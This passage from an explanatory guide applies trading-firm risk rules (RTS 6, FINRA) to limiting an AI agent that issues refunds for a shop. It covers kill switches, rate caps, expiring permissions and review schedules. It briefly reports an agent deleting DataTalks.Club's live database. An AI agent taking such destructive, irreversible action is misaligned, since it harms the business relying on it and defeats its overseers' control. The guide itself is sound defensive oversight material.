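Suppose the owner assumed two hours, but the rehearsal takes three. With a burst of 5 refunds and 10 more an hour, the agent can issue 35 refunds instead of 25, and the possible loss rises from $5,000 to $7,000. Lowering the rate to 6 an hour reduces the maximum to 23 refunds, or $4,600.

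RTS 6 requires trading firms to have a kill switch that works immediately, according to a summary by the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys. It also sets two conditions that suit agents. A firm must always know which program, trader or client is responsible for an order, so that it can withdraw the right orders. Similarly, if the shop runs four agents under one login, an employee may have to stop all of them to stop the faulty one. The firm's compliance staff must also be able, at all times, to reach someone with access to the switch.

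The rehearsal should include restoring a backup. In March 2026 an agent deleted the live database of DataTalks.Club, an online course platform, and the hosting company took about a day to restore it. The founder, Alexey Grigorev, then turned on deletion protection, stored backups in more places and began testing daily that they could be restored. Chandler notes that none of these measures changed the agent.

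#### Starting small

A test copy never matches the real shop completely, so the first live limits should be tighter than the final ones. RTS 6 requires trading firms to set limits before they deploy a program, covering the number of securities and markets it trades in, the size of its positions, and the price, value and number of its orders. The regulation calls for cautious early limits and closer monitoring while they apply. Firms in the FCA's review started with small pilot trades and examined them closely. The shop could begin with a $50 cap and five refunds a day, have an employee read every one, and raise the limits after a few weeks without errors.

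### How limits decay

A limit that passed every test can stop working without anyone deciding to remove it. This probably happens most often when someone raises a limit temporarily and nobody lowers it again. Citigroup, for example, loosened a control during the pandemic and had still not tightened it two years later. FINRA's *Market Access Controls*, an earlier set of inspection findings, criticised firms for not making sure that temporary increases ended, and the regulator was still reporting the same fault in December 2025.

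The remedy is to set an end date for every increase when approving it. If the shop raises its refund cap to $500 for December, the harness should automatically restore the $200 cap on 1 January. FINRA also advises firms to check that such resets work. A limit left in logging mode is a similar danger, because it appears in the settings but blocks nothing.

Standing permissions accumulate and weaken the limits on an agent. An employee who is tired of approval prompts may allow the agent to run any command of a certain kind, as many Claude Code users have done, and the permission remains after the job is finished. Permissions can be set to expire, for example after 30 days without use, and the employee can renew those still needed.

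Other limits become too loose because the work changes. In one of the inspections behind *Market Access Controls*, a broker had set a credit limit of several billion dollars for a client who used hundreds of thousands of dollars a day. A limit thousands of times larger than normal use is unlikely to stop an error before it does serious damage. The shop can look for loose limits by comparing each one with the largest legitimate action of the past three months.

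New ways for the agent to lose money also appear after the limits are set. A supplier may add a way to issue store credit, or an employee may save a new token on the agent's computer. The old limits still work as designed but no longer cover every route.

### A schedule for review

American brokers must review their market access controls at least once a year and document the review. FINRA found that some firms had no inventory of the systems, controls and thresholds they had reviewed. RTS 6 also requires a yearly assessment, in which risk staff write a report, internal auditors check it, senior managers approve it, and the firm fixes any problems reported. As part of this assessment, the chapter *Resilience of Trading Systems* requires firms to test that their systems and controls can withstand a larger flow of orders. The shop could run an equivalent test by sending many refund requests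 at once and checking that the counter still stops at its limit.

A year is a long time for an agent whose model and tools may change every few weeks. None of these sources shows which interval works best, but a reasonable schedule for the shop would be:

| When | What to do |
|---|---|
| Every week | Read the refusals, and look for expired increases and limits still in logging mode |
| Every month | Compare each limit with recent legitimate actions, and remove unused permissions |
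| Every three months | Rehearse the stop outside working hours, and restore a backup |
| After a change to the model, tools, harness or credentials | Plant the slips again, and try every known route to each forbidden effect |
| Every year | List the worst cases again, and have someone who did not set the limits review them |

Each task needs a named person assigned to it, and someone has to keep the written procedures current. Some of the trading firms that the FCA reviewed had let theirs go out of date.

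Tests that follow a change are run only if somebody notices the change. Some firms in the FCA's review look back for changes that staff wrongly classed as minor. An AI provider may also update a model without the shop doing anything, so the harness should record the model's version with every action and alert an employee when the version changes.
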